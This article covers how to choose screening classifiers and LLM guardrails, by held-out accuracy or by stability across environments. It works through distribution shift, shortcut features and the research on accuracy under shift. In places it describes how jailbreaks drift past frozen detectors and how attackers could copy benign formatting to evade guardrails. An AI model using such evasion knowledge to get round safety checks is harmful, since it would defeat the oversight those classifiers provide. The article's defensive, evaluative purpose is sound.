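# Choosing classifiers by stability across environments or by held-out accuracy when deployment data differ

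## The problem of choosing a screening classifier

A screening classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, such as a comment on a news site or a request to a chatbot, is harmful. Platforms use these classifiers to hide abusive comments. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to check the model's inputs or outputs and stop a request for help with a cyberattack even if the model would have answered it. Classifiers that guard a language model are often called "guardrails".

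A team that needs a screening classifier usually has several to choose from and must choose using the labelled examples it has. The usual rule is to pick the classifier with the highest held-out accuracy, which is accuracy on examples kept out of training but drawn from the same sources as the training data. A rival rule is to compare several sources and prefer features or models whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them, even if this lowers accuracy somewhat. Held-out accuracy would be a good estimate of accuracy in use if the labelled examples resembled the traffic the classifier will meet, but they seldom do.

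### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most screening classifiers produce a score, which somebody has to turn into a decision. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a typical arrangement at Google DeepMind, meant to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their classifier is a probe, a small model that uses the internal activations the language model already computes when it processes a prompt. The probe gives each prompt a score, and if the score is above a threshold, the system can step in.

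Such a system can make two kinds of mistake. Missed harm is harmful text that scores below the threshold, and the missed-harm rate (many papers say "false negative rate") is the share of harmful texts that get through. A false alarm is benign text that scores above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate ("false positive rate") is the share of benign texts that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold reduces missed harm but raises false alarms, so the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates on validation data, the labelled examples they used for making choices. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on innocent cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. The first weight is the highest because attacks are very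 rare in their traffic and they wanted to almost never flag an ordinary user.

AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It does not account for prevalence, the share of examples that are harmful, which can be tiny in screening. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

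A hypothetical classifier that misses 10% of harmful text and flags 1% of benign text is right 94.5% of the time on a balanced test set, where about 99% of its flags are correct. If 0.04% of a million prompts are harmful, the same classifier flags 360 of the 400 harmful prompts and 9,996 harmless ones, so roughly 3.5% of its flags are correct.

### Where the labelled examples come from

One remedy is to label a random sample of live traffic and test on that, but at a prevalence of 0.04%, a team would have to label about 250,000 prompts to find a hundred harmful ones. Outsiders cannot use this method at all. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) says that testing on providers' user traffic would be the most accurate method but that privacy restrictions rule it out.

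Teams usually collect harmful examples from public collections of attacks or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. They get their benign examples somewhere else. Piet and colleagues took 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) from an existing collection and a website where users posted and voted on them. Their 19,650 benign prompts came from WildChat, a log of real chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues combined attacks curated by security experts with benign prompts drawn largely from Google's own users. Of the 18 datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any sign of an example's source helps a classifier guess its label.

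Harmful and benign examples collected this way also differ in length, layout, spelling and any template used to write them, and a classifier can learn to rely on any of these differences. Such a feature is called a shortcut if it predicts the label in the available data for reasons that may not hold in deployment, when the classifier runs on live traffic. Markov and colleagues found this problem with identity terms. Earlier versions of their model rated the phrase "black women." by itself as hateful with high confidence, a bias they trace to the training data.

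Live traffic also differs from public data as a whole. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's traffic. They plausibly attribute this to the live prompts, which were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate, while the public texts were short and often came from Wikipedia or Twitter. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that detectors trained on existing toxicity datasets did similarly poorly on real queries to an open-source chatbot.

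Users also change over time. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it. Its missed-harm rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months of 2023. Part of that data stream is a reconstruction (they sampled jailbreaks from the website in proportion to each day's net votes), so the figure reflects what was popular there and only indirectly what people typed into chatbots. More recent evidence comes from a product in use. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the security vendor Sangfor, count 15 new threat scenarios for its guardrail in two months. These included old harms in a new form, such as requests rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and new harms in plain language, such as requests for help with gambling. The count is the vendor's own, but it is hard to see how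 a validation set frozen before those two months could have covered all of the scenarios.

Unlabelled traffic can still be used to estimate a classifier's false-alarm rate. Nearly all of the traffic is benign, so the share of conversations that the classifier blocks is a reasonable estimate. Two Anthropic papers use this method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses refusal rates from the first week after deployment. Missed harm can't be estimated this way, because a harmful prompt that gets past the classifier is logged the same way as a harmless one. Both papers therefore use constructed attacks to measure it.

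### Environments and kinds of shift

An environment is a set of data gathered under one set of conditions. In screening, that might be one platform, one month or one public dataset. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formal definition: each environment e has its own probability distribution P(Xᵉ, Yᵉ) over inputs X and labels Y, and its examples are drawn independently from that distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), like many other papers, uses "domain" for the same thing. Environments are useful only if someone keeps them separate. Arjovsky and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers habitually pool and shuffle their data, which destroys the record of what varied from source to source.

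Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for training and validation and the data encountered in deployment. *Shift Happens* (2021) writes it as P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y). *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) points out that if the training and test domains may differ arbitrarily, no predictor has any guarantee. Every selection rule therefore relies on some part of the distribution staying the same, and it helps to know which parts can change.

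**Inputs.** In covariate shift P(X) changes while P(Y | X) does not. A classifier built on forum comments now meets long chatbot prompts, say, but the same text would still get the same label. Jalaldoust and colleagues show what this does to a classifier h with loss function L. In the discrete case its expected loss in deployment is

R\*(h) = Σₓ P\*(x) Σᵧ P(y | x) L(y, h(x)),

where only P\*(x), the new distribution of inputs, differs from before. The classifier is exactly as good or bad on each particular text as it ever was. It can still do much worse overall if the new traffic is full of texts that it always handled badly, or that never came up in validation.

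**Prevalence.** In prior probability shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays fixed. Harmful and benign texts each look as they did before, but the mix is different. Missed-harm rate, false-alarm rate and AUC stay the same because none of them depends on the mix. Accuracy and the share of correct flags do depend on it, as the made-up classifier above showed. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) adds that P(Y | X) need not stay the same, so a text scored as 70% likely to be harmful may now have a different probability of being harmful. If the team knows the new prevalence, it can correct the scores with Bayes' theorem.

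The relation between a feature and the label can change between validation and deployment. Suppose most validation prompts with elaborate headings are attacks, because the attacks came from a website whose users liked elaborate headings. In deployment, ordinary people write such headings too, so P(Y | feature) changes. This can happen even when P(Y | X) for the whole text stays the same, and anyone who reads the full prompt can still tell whether it is harmful. The heading is only part of the prompt, and its association with the label depended on which prompts somebody chose to collect.

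When the labelling policy differs, the same text can get a different label, so P(Y | X) changes. Markov and colleagues stress that no widely agreed categorization of undesired content exists; their scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence, though the sentence might be unobjectionable in fiction. Policies also change over time, and Ming and colleagues mention newly regulated content as a source of gaps. Piet and colleagues rule out this kind of shift by assuming that a given prompt's label stays constant. That seems reasonable for ten months of jailbreaks under one set of labelling rules, but riskier for a team that combines public datasets labelled under different definitions of harm.

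These changes tend to arrive together. A classifier that moves from a comment section to a chatbot may well face all four at once.

### Features, models and settings

"Selection" can mean choosing features, trained models or training settings. A team selects features when it decides what information the classifier may use, for instance by stripping out formatting before training. It selects among trained models when it keeps one of several finished classifiers, as Kramár and colleagues did when they trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the resulting probe with the lowest validation loss. It selects training settings when it compares learning rates, network designs or penalty strengths and then trains the final model with the best-performing option. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use "model selection" for choosing settings, network designs or saved stages of a training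 run, and they insist that this choice needs its own assumption about how the test data relate to the training data.

A result about one of these acts may not carry over to another. Showing that a feature is invariant, meaning that its stated relation to the label is the same in every environment considered, does not show that a trained network relies on it. Even if a training method that penalizes instability does badly in an experiment, it may still be sensible to prefer the more stable of two finished classifiers. Much of the research on invariance concerns training methods, while a team with several finished classifiers has the narrower problem of choosing among them.

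### Candidates A and B

Later sections return to the following invented example. A team has two finished classifiers and two validation environments. Half of the examples in each environment are harmful. Candidate A classifies requests by their meaning, and Candidate B classifies them by formatting that is typical of their source.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
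| Candidate A (meaning) | 75% right | 75% right | unknown |
| Candidate B (formatting) | 90% right | 80% right | unknown |

To keep the arithmetic simple, each candidate answers only "harmful" or "benign" and errs equally often on both classes. A therefore misses 25% of the harmful text and raises false alarms on 25% of the benign text in both environments. For B, both rates are 10% in environment 1 and 20% in environment 2. With equal error rates on both classes and ties counted as half, AUC equals accuracy, so the comparison is the same whichever the team reports. These false-alarm rates are too high for deployment to real users, but the example uses them because they are copied from a well-known test.

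That test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. They flip 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then colour every image red or green so that colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Shape corresponds to candidate A and colour to candidate B.

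*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this problem to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bit X₁ equals Y with probability 0.75 in every environment, and the bit X₂ equals Y with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1 depending on the environment, with independent errors. If the errors of A and B are independent in the same way, combining the two classifiers gains nothing over using B alone in the two validation environments. When they disagree, the odds in favor of B's answer are 9 to 1 in environment 1 and 4 to 1 in environment 2, against 3 to 1 for A's in both, so the best guess always follows B.

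The analogy with screening is imperfect. Because labels are flipped at random, a Colored MNIST image does not determine its label, and its colour affects how likely each label is. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz contrast this dataset with the other six image datasets they use, where the domain changes the pictures but probably not the correct label for a given picture. Screening under a settled policy is more like those six. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) contains a closer variant, in which P(Y | X) is the same in every environment and the experimenters only choose which examples to keep. They keep an image whose colour matches its label with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the environment, and a mismatched one with the remaining probability. The link between colour and label then comes entirely from this selection, much as a formatting shortcut gets into a collection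 of attack datasets.

The designers also chose the 10% in the test environment. For candidate B to do that badly in deployment, formatting would have to indicate the wrong label nine times out of ten, which might happen if attackers learned to copy the formatting of ordinary prompts. If formatting merely stopped predicting the label, B would be right half the time. The team cannot tell from its two validation environments which of these will happen, or whether B will keep scoring 80%.

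## Held-out accuracy as a selection rule

To apply this rule, a team scores every candidate on the same validation examples, which no candidate saw in training, and keeps the most accurate one. If one kind of mistake matters more than the other, the team can use a weighted error rate instead, as Kramár and colleagues did for their threshold. The rule is attractive because, if deployment resembles validation, it comes with a guarantee that holds however the classifiers work internally.

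### The guarantee when nothing shifts

Let s(h) be the share of n validation examples that candidate h gets right, and acc(h) the probability that it is right on a fresh example from the same distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives for independent examples

P(|s(h) − acc(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

This covers one candidate named in advance. A team names its winner after seeing all the scores, and the top scorer among many is likelier than the rest to have been lucky. The union bound deals with this by adding up the failure probabilities: the chance that at least one of K estimates is off by more than ε is at most 2K exp(−2nε²). Setting that to 5% and solving gives

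ε = √( ln(2K / 0.05) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples and 100 candidates, ln(4,000) is about 8.29 and ε is about 0.020. So with 95% confidence, all 100 estimates are within about 2 percentage points of their true values. The selected classifier can be up to about 4 points worse than the best candidate, since its score may be 2 points too high and the best candidate's 2 points too low.

Increasing the number of candidates from one to a million only widens the margin from 1.4 points to 3. The number of examples matters much more, and only harmful examples count toward the missed-harm rate. If 100 of the 10,000 examples are harmful, the same formula gives a margin of 20 points on each candidate's missed-harm rate, which is too wide to choose between decent classifiers.

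Only one step needs deployment to match validation. Hoeffding's inequality ties s(h) to the expected accuracy under whatever distribution produced the validation examples, and the union bound makes no assumption about distributions at all. To conclude anything about live traffic, the team has to add that acc(h) is the same there. Without that assumption the error has two parts:

|s(h) − acc_dep(h)| ≤ |s(h) − acc(h)| + |acc(h) − acc_dep(h)|,

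where acc_dep(h) is the accuracy in deployment. More validation examples shrink the first part and do nothing to the second. A proposition in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) shows how bad the second part can get. There are cases in which the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss on one distribution is nearly perfect there and fails on another. That predictor is already optimal for the first distribution, so more data from it would not help.

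In the example of candidates A and B, pooling the two environments equally gives A an accuracy of 75% and B 85%. With 10,000 examples and two candidates, the margin of error is 1.5 points, so the 10-point difference is not noise and the rule picks B. This is the correct choice if deployment is any mixture of the two environments, because B will be right at least 80% of the time.

### When the ranking survives a shift

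The rule still picks the better classifier when accuracy drops in deployment, as long as the candidates keep their order. Suppose A stays at 75% in deployment. B is then the better choice whenever formatting gives the right answer more than 75% of the time. If formatting becomes uninformative in a share w of the traffic and works as before in the rest, B's accuracy is 85 − 35w, which falls below A's once w passes about 29%. If attackers make formatting misleading 90% of the time in that share, B's accuracy is 85 − 75w, which falls below A's once w passes about 13%.

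Now suppose the team has many candidates, each of which follows formatting on a random share q of texts and meaning on the others. Let p be the accuracy of formatting in deployment, in percent. Then

held-out accuracy = 75 + 10q

deployment accuracy = 75 + (p − 75)q.

When deployment accuracy is plotted against held-out accuracy, the candidates fall on a straight line with slope (p − 75)/10. If p is 80, the slope is 0.5, and classifiers with higher held-out accuracy also do better in deployment. If p is 50, each additional point of held-out accuracy lowers deployment accuracy by 2.5 points. The slope for real classifiers has to be measured, and researchers can do this only on datasets where both the held-out and deployment data are labelled.

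In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues made the best-known comparison of models' accuracy on held-out data (in-distribution or ID accuracy) with their accuracy on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution or OOD accuracy). Teney, Lin and colleagues describe the result as an almost systematic linear correlation in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). Accuracy typically drops on the new data, but the models that were more accurate on the held-out data are usually still more accurate.

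Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, state the property formally. For some number a and some small tolerance t, every model f satisfies

|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ t.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 95% to 99% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 75%. If a is positive and two models' held-out scores differ by more than 2t on this scale, the inequality implies that the models rank in the same order on the new data, as the selection rule requires. If a is negative, the order reverses.

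Miller and colleagues concluded that developers could "focus on a single metric". Whether this is safe depends on why the line appears. Teney and colleagues summarize an explanation by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, which assumes that each data point is about as likely to appear in the old data as in the new, and that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong. Candidates A and B badly violate the second assumption. Their errors are independent, so A is right on three quarters of the examples that B gets wrong, and a shift that makes those examples more common will favour A. Held-out accuracy would be a much safer way to rank two classifiers that use the same features in slightly different amounts.

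### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes held-out accuracy can't distinguish between candidates. If formatting had been right 75% of the time in validation, every candidate in the family above would have scored 75%, whatever its q, and they could still have differed in deployment. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and objective don't determine which of several predictive features a model should use, so models with the same held-out performance can behave differently after a shift.

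Classifiers with similar held-out accuracy can perform differently on other data even if they differ only in random seed, which sets such things as a model's starting weights. Teney and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Copies trained from different seeds did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their scores varied widely on a test set designed to detect reliance on shortcuts.

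Small differences in score are nearly as uninformative as ties. In the original family, where formatting is right 85% of the time in validation, a 2-point difference in held-out accuracy corresponds to a difference of 0.2 in q. That difference in q lowers deployment accuracy by 5 points if formatting is no longer predictive, and by 13 points if formatting is wrong nine times in ten. But 2 points is also the margin of error with a hundred candidates. A team that trains one design from a hundred seeds and keeps the top scorer may therefore be choosing almost at random with respect to q, the property it most needs to know about.

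### Inverse correlations

When held-out accuracy and accuracy under shift are inversely correlated, the rule picks the candidate that will do worst in deployment. For a while, researchers thought this rarely happened outside constructed examples. Florian Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many image models on a variety of datasets and plotted accuracy under shift against held-out accuracy. They never saw a falling line, only four other patterns: a rising line, a vertical line (equal held-out accuracy, different accuracy under shift), a low horizontal line where every model failed under shift, and no clear trend.

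Teney and colleagues suspected that the experimental designs obscured it. They used Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of lymph-node tissue images whose test images come from a hospital absent from training. They started with ten copies of one network, each pretrained from a different seed. They froze all but the last layer and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained 24,000 more in groups of 24 with an added penalty. The penalty sums the dot products of each pair's gradients with respect to the network's features, so it is low when the classifiers in a group are sensitive to different features.

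In nearly all of the ten copies, the ordinary classifiers with higher held-out accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The effect was small, and in some copies it is visible only on a magnified plot. The penalized classifiers covered a wider range and showed the pattern more clearly. As their held-out accuracy increased, their accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell.

The pattern disappears easily. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs, with all ten copies together, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. The copies differ in overall accuracy at the new hospital, which hides the trend within each copy, and fixing the number of epochs removes most of the variation that produced the trend.

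They criticize other studies for a more basic problem, comparing only models with high held-out accuracy. One comparison of image networks discarded every model whose held-out accuracy was below the maximum, and another tuned all its methods to 98–99% on held-out data and then reported no correlation. Excluding models with lower held-out accuracy makes it impossible to tell whether one of them would have done better after the shift.

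Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, but they acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often such patterns occur in practice. One of the four is Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset whose designers reversed the link between bird and background in the test images. In another, which is closer to screening, a small language model sorts the abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the test papers come from a different period. The penalized classifiers on Camelyon17 aren't a typical pool of candidates, because the experimenters chose the settings to produce a wide range of held-out accuracies. The best published methods for Camelyon17 beat all of these classifiers on both measures, so the trade-off may not be inherent to the task, though a team whose pool is already fixed could still face it.

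Mislabelled training data can also contribute to an inverse line. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, found one on a dataset of satellite images when the labels were noisy. The usual rising line returned when the labels were clean, or when training on noisy labels stopped before the models had fitted every example, including the mislabelled ones. Labels for harmful text are often disputed, so a team that trains its candidates to fit them perfectly has some reason to worry about an inverse line.

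Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report results that can be used to test the selection rule. They compare five training methods on five datasets. One method is empirical risk minimization (ERM), ordinary training that minimizes average loss on the pooled training data. Their own method, the generative classifier, learns what the examples of each class look like and picks the class under which a new example is most probable. They tune every method on in-distribution validation data because, they argue, nobody can realistically know the shift in advance. For each method they report in-distribution accuracy and accuracy either after a shift or on the group of examples where the method is least accurate.

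Choosing the method with the highest in-distribution accuracy gives the best result on the second measure in three of the five datasets, including Camelyon17. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the result is half a point below the best. The largest shortfall, 8 points, is on Civil Comments, the only text dataset of the five, which contains comments from news sites labelled for toxicity. There, ERM gets 90.6% in distribution and 53.3% on its worst group, while the generative classifier gets 79.8% and 61.4%. Some of this reversal may be unrelated to shortcuts. Most of the comments are harmless, so a classifier that flags more readily can lose overall accuracy and gain on groups of toxic comments, and a different threshold might have closed part of the gap.

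### Benchmarks that cannot reveal the harm

The most common finding is still that models with higher held-out accuracy also have higher accuracy in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern mostly reflects the choice of test data, rather than showing that shortcuts rarely matter. They call a benchmark misspecified if a shortcut still works in its test environment, because models that rely on the shortcut will do well there and the benchmark will reward the reliance it is meant to expose.

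They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition, that the correlation between shortcut and label must reverse in the test data or become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. In the running example, formatting must therefore predict the label correctly less than 75% of the time. Colored MNIST easily meets this condition, because colour agrees with the label in only 10% of its test images. If its designers had chosen 80%, the shortcut would have been weaker than in the pooled training data, but the colour classifier would still have had the higher test accuracy.

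Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited still show accuracy on the line and so fail. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article on this work, the audit drew on DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used benchmark collections, and many of their image datasets failed. This would help explain why ERM performed about as well as specialized methods when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them on DomainBed. The article also describes a case where the harm is real, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need to be found.

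One difficulty with the argument is that if every benchmark with a rising line is misspecified, no rising line can count as evidence that shortcuts are mostly harmless. A sceptic can reply that many of these datasets came from real hospitals, cameras and websites, so if shortcuts usually keep working there, they may usually keep working in deployment too. For a team choosing a classifier, the dispute depends on whether its deployment data will be more like the benchmarks where shortcuts keep working or more like the untreated patients, and the team can't determine that from the benchmarks.

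The team also can't simply pick a harder benchmark and trust its ranking. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares how training methods rank on several datasets designed to expose shortcuts. Methods that do well on Waterbirds tend to do badly on NICO++, another image dataset, and vice versa. In question answering, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that the datasets researchers use for testing under shift differ vastly in how well they reveal known shortcuts.

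### Subsets on which the ranking reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues answer the sceptic differently. They argue that even when models with higher held-out accuracy tend to do better on a shifted test set as a whole, they can tend to do worse on a large part of it. Their method for finding such parts, OODSelect, needs labelled examples from the shifted distribution and hundreds or thousands of trained models. It records which models get each example right, then searches for a subset of S examples on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their held-out accuracy. Trying every subset is impossible, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to S.

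They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest subsets that meet this standard vary a great deal in size:

| Test data | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest reversed subset | Correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
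| VLCS (photographs from another collection) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found strong positive correlations for Camelyon17 across 944 models of many designs. This does not contradict the negative correlations reported by Teney and colleagues, which appeared among classifiers built on the same pretrained network. A team choosing between checkpoints from one training run is closer to the situation Teney and colleagues studied.

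One objection to OODSelect is that anyone who searches long enough for a subset with a reversed ranking will find one. This is true when there are only two models. On the pooled validation data, only A is right on 11.25% of examples, only B is right on 21.25%, and both are right or both are wrong on the remaining 67.5%. Dropping slightly more than 10% of the examples, all chosen from those that only B gets right, makes A more accurate on the nearly 90% that remain, without any distribution shift.

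Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues guard against this by splitting the models. They choose the subset using 60% of them, tune the search on another 20%, and report correlations for the remaining 20%. If the models' errors were unrelated, a subset chosen to reverse the correlation in one group would not reverse it in another. The reversal also persists, though weaker, when the test models come from entirely different families of network. Random subsets of reasonable size keep the positive correlation. Picking the examples that look least like the training data doesn't produce the reversal either, so searching for unusual texts is unlikely to find the ones that cause it.

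These checks make it hard to dismiss the subsets as accidents of the search, but their sizes are easy to misread. The experimenters fix the size S in advance, and the search can fill the subset with examples on which all models do about equally well. In the A and B example, such examples make up three quarters of the reversed subset. So a reversed subset containing 47% of Civil Comments doesn't mean that shortcuts do harm on 47% of the comments.

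Shortcuts may also not always be the cause. A better model that correctly judges a mislabelled comment gets marked wrong, so label errors could produce the same reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the examples models most often misclassify show correlations near zero. For the 5,000 hardest comments the correlation is 0.00, which suggests that practically every model failed on them. But mislabelled comments that weaker models happen to get "right" would not be in that group, so this control doesn't rule them out as a cause. The X-ray subset can be partly described. One category of pleural conditions (conditions of the lining of the lungs) has a prevalence of 68% in it, against 61% overall, while the share of X-rays with no finding hardly changes. There is no such information for most of the other datasets. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Salaudeen and colleagues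 write more cautiously that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of aggregation, where the preprint has "is often".

OODSelect can't serve as a selection rule because it needs deployment labels, which the team lacks, but it does show why the mix of traffic matters. Choosing by held-out accuracy would work well if the team's traffic had the same mix as the full Civil Comments test set, given the correlation of 0.98. If the traffic consisted mainly of the 25,000 selected comments, the same rule would tend to pick one of the worse classifiers. Attackers can partly control this mix by continuing to send whatever gets past the classifier.

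## Stability across environments as a selection rule

A team can evaluate classifiers in each environment separately, rather than on pooled validation data, and prefer the one whose scores are equally trustworthy in all of them. The idea is that a relation between score and label that held on several platforms, or in several months, is more likely to hold in deployment than one that varied. In the running example, the team would choose A for its consistency, even though B is more accurate.

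### What has to stay the same

Let f(X) be anything a program can compute from a text X, such as whether it contains headings, or the score of a finished classifier. It is invariant over a set of environments if

P(Y | f(X) = v, environment e) = P(Y | f(X) = v, environment e′)

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value v that occurs in both. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the expected value of Y given f(X) be the same. For a label that is either harmful (1) or benign (0) this makes no difference, because the expected value is the probability of harm.

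When candidate A answers "harmful", it is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its answer is invariant. Candidate B's "harmful" answer is not invariant, because it is right 90% of the time in environment 1 and 80% in environment 2.

A classifier can have equal accuracy across environments without being invariant. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful text and falsely flags 30% of benign text on one platform, but misses 30% and falsely flags 10% on another. If half of the text on each platform is harmful, its accuracy is 80% on both, but its flags are right 75% of the time on the first and 87.5% on the second. An invariant classifier's accuracy can also vary. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones in every environment, and its score shows which cases are which. Its accuracy is 88% where four fifths of the texts are clear and 67% where only one fifth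 are. It is still invariant because each score is equally reliable in both environments, and accuracy differs only because the mix of texts does.

Invariance also doesn't mean that f(X) has the same distribution in every environment. A and B both flag exactly half of the texts in each environment, so their flagging rates don't distinguish them. Requiring equal distributions can also reduce accuracy. If 5% of the text on one platform is harmful and 50% on another, an accurate classifier has to flag more on the second. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) raises this objection to training methods that force a model's features to have the same distribution in every environment.

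The difference between P(Y | f(X)) and P(f(X) | Y) matters most in screening, where P(f(X) | Y) gives the missed-harm and false-alarm rates. Suppose A kept both rates at 25% but met an environment where only 10% of the text was harmful. Its flags would then be right 25% of the time instead of 75%, so A would fail the definition even though its error rates hadn't changed. By Bayes' theorem, stable error rates guarantee invariance only if prevalence is also stable. The prevalence of a benchmark dataset usually reflects how somebody assembled it, so a team should probably reweight its environments to a common prevalence before computing any of the signals below. Reweighting can't help with a dataset that has only one class, like eleven of the 18 in Fomin's collection, because P(Y | f(X)) is then 0 or 1 whatever the classifier does.

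The result also depends on the choice of f. If the labelling policy is settled, P(Y | X) is the same in every environment, so the whole text counts as an invariant feature, including its formatting. According to *Risk Extrapolation*, methods that promote only invariant prediction are therefore not expected to improve on ordinary training in this case. The definition can still distinguish between trained classifiers when f is a classifier's score, because a score keeps only part of the information in the text, and B's score keeps only the formatting.

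### The causal argument

The usual reason for expecting a relation that held in two environments to hold in a third is that it reflects a cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the variables that directly cause Y. Call this set S\*. They assume that in every environment e

Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ restricted to S\*, εᵉ),

where the function g is always the same, and the noise εᵉ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the causes can then change in any way, and so can every other variable apart from Y, without affecting P(Y | direct causes). An effect of Y has no such protection. If something changes the way Y produces the effect, the effect becomes a different kind of evidence about Y.

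Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with numbers. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on X₂ alone gives σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both variables, the coefficient on X₁ is only 0.091 in the first and 0.048 in the second, because the regression puts nearly all the weight on X₂. This last regression predicts best in each training environment, but it is useless if somebody later sets X₂ to a million, while the regression on X₁ alone would be unaffected.

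Screening fits this scheme only loosely. If annotators apply a written policy, the content of a text causes its label, Y. If Y instead stands for the writer's intent, content and formatting are both effects of Y. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, allow for stable effects as well as causes. In their lung cancer example, smoking is a cause, an infection visible on an X-ray is a stable effect, and technicians' marks on the X-ray vary by hospital. On this view, the meaning of a request could be invariant without causing Y, and formatting would vary across environments as the technicians' marks do.

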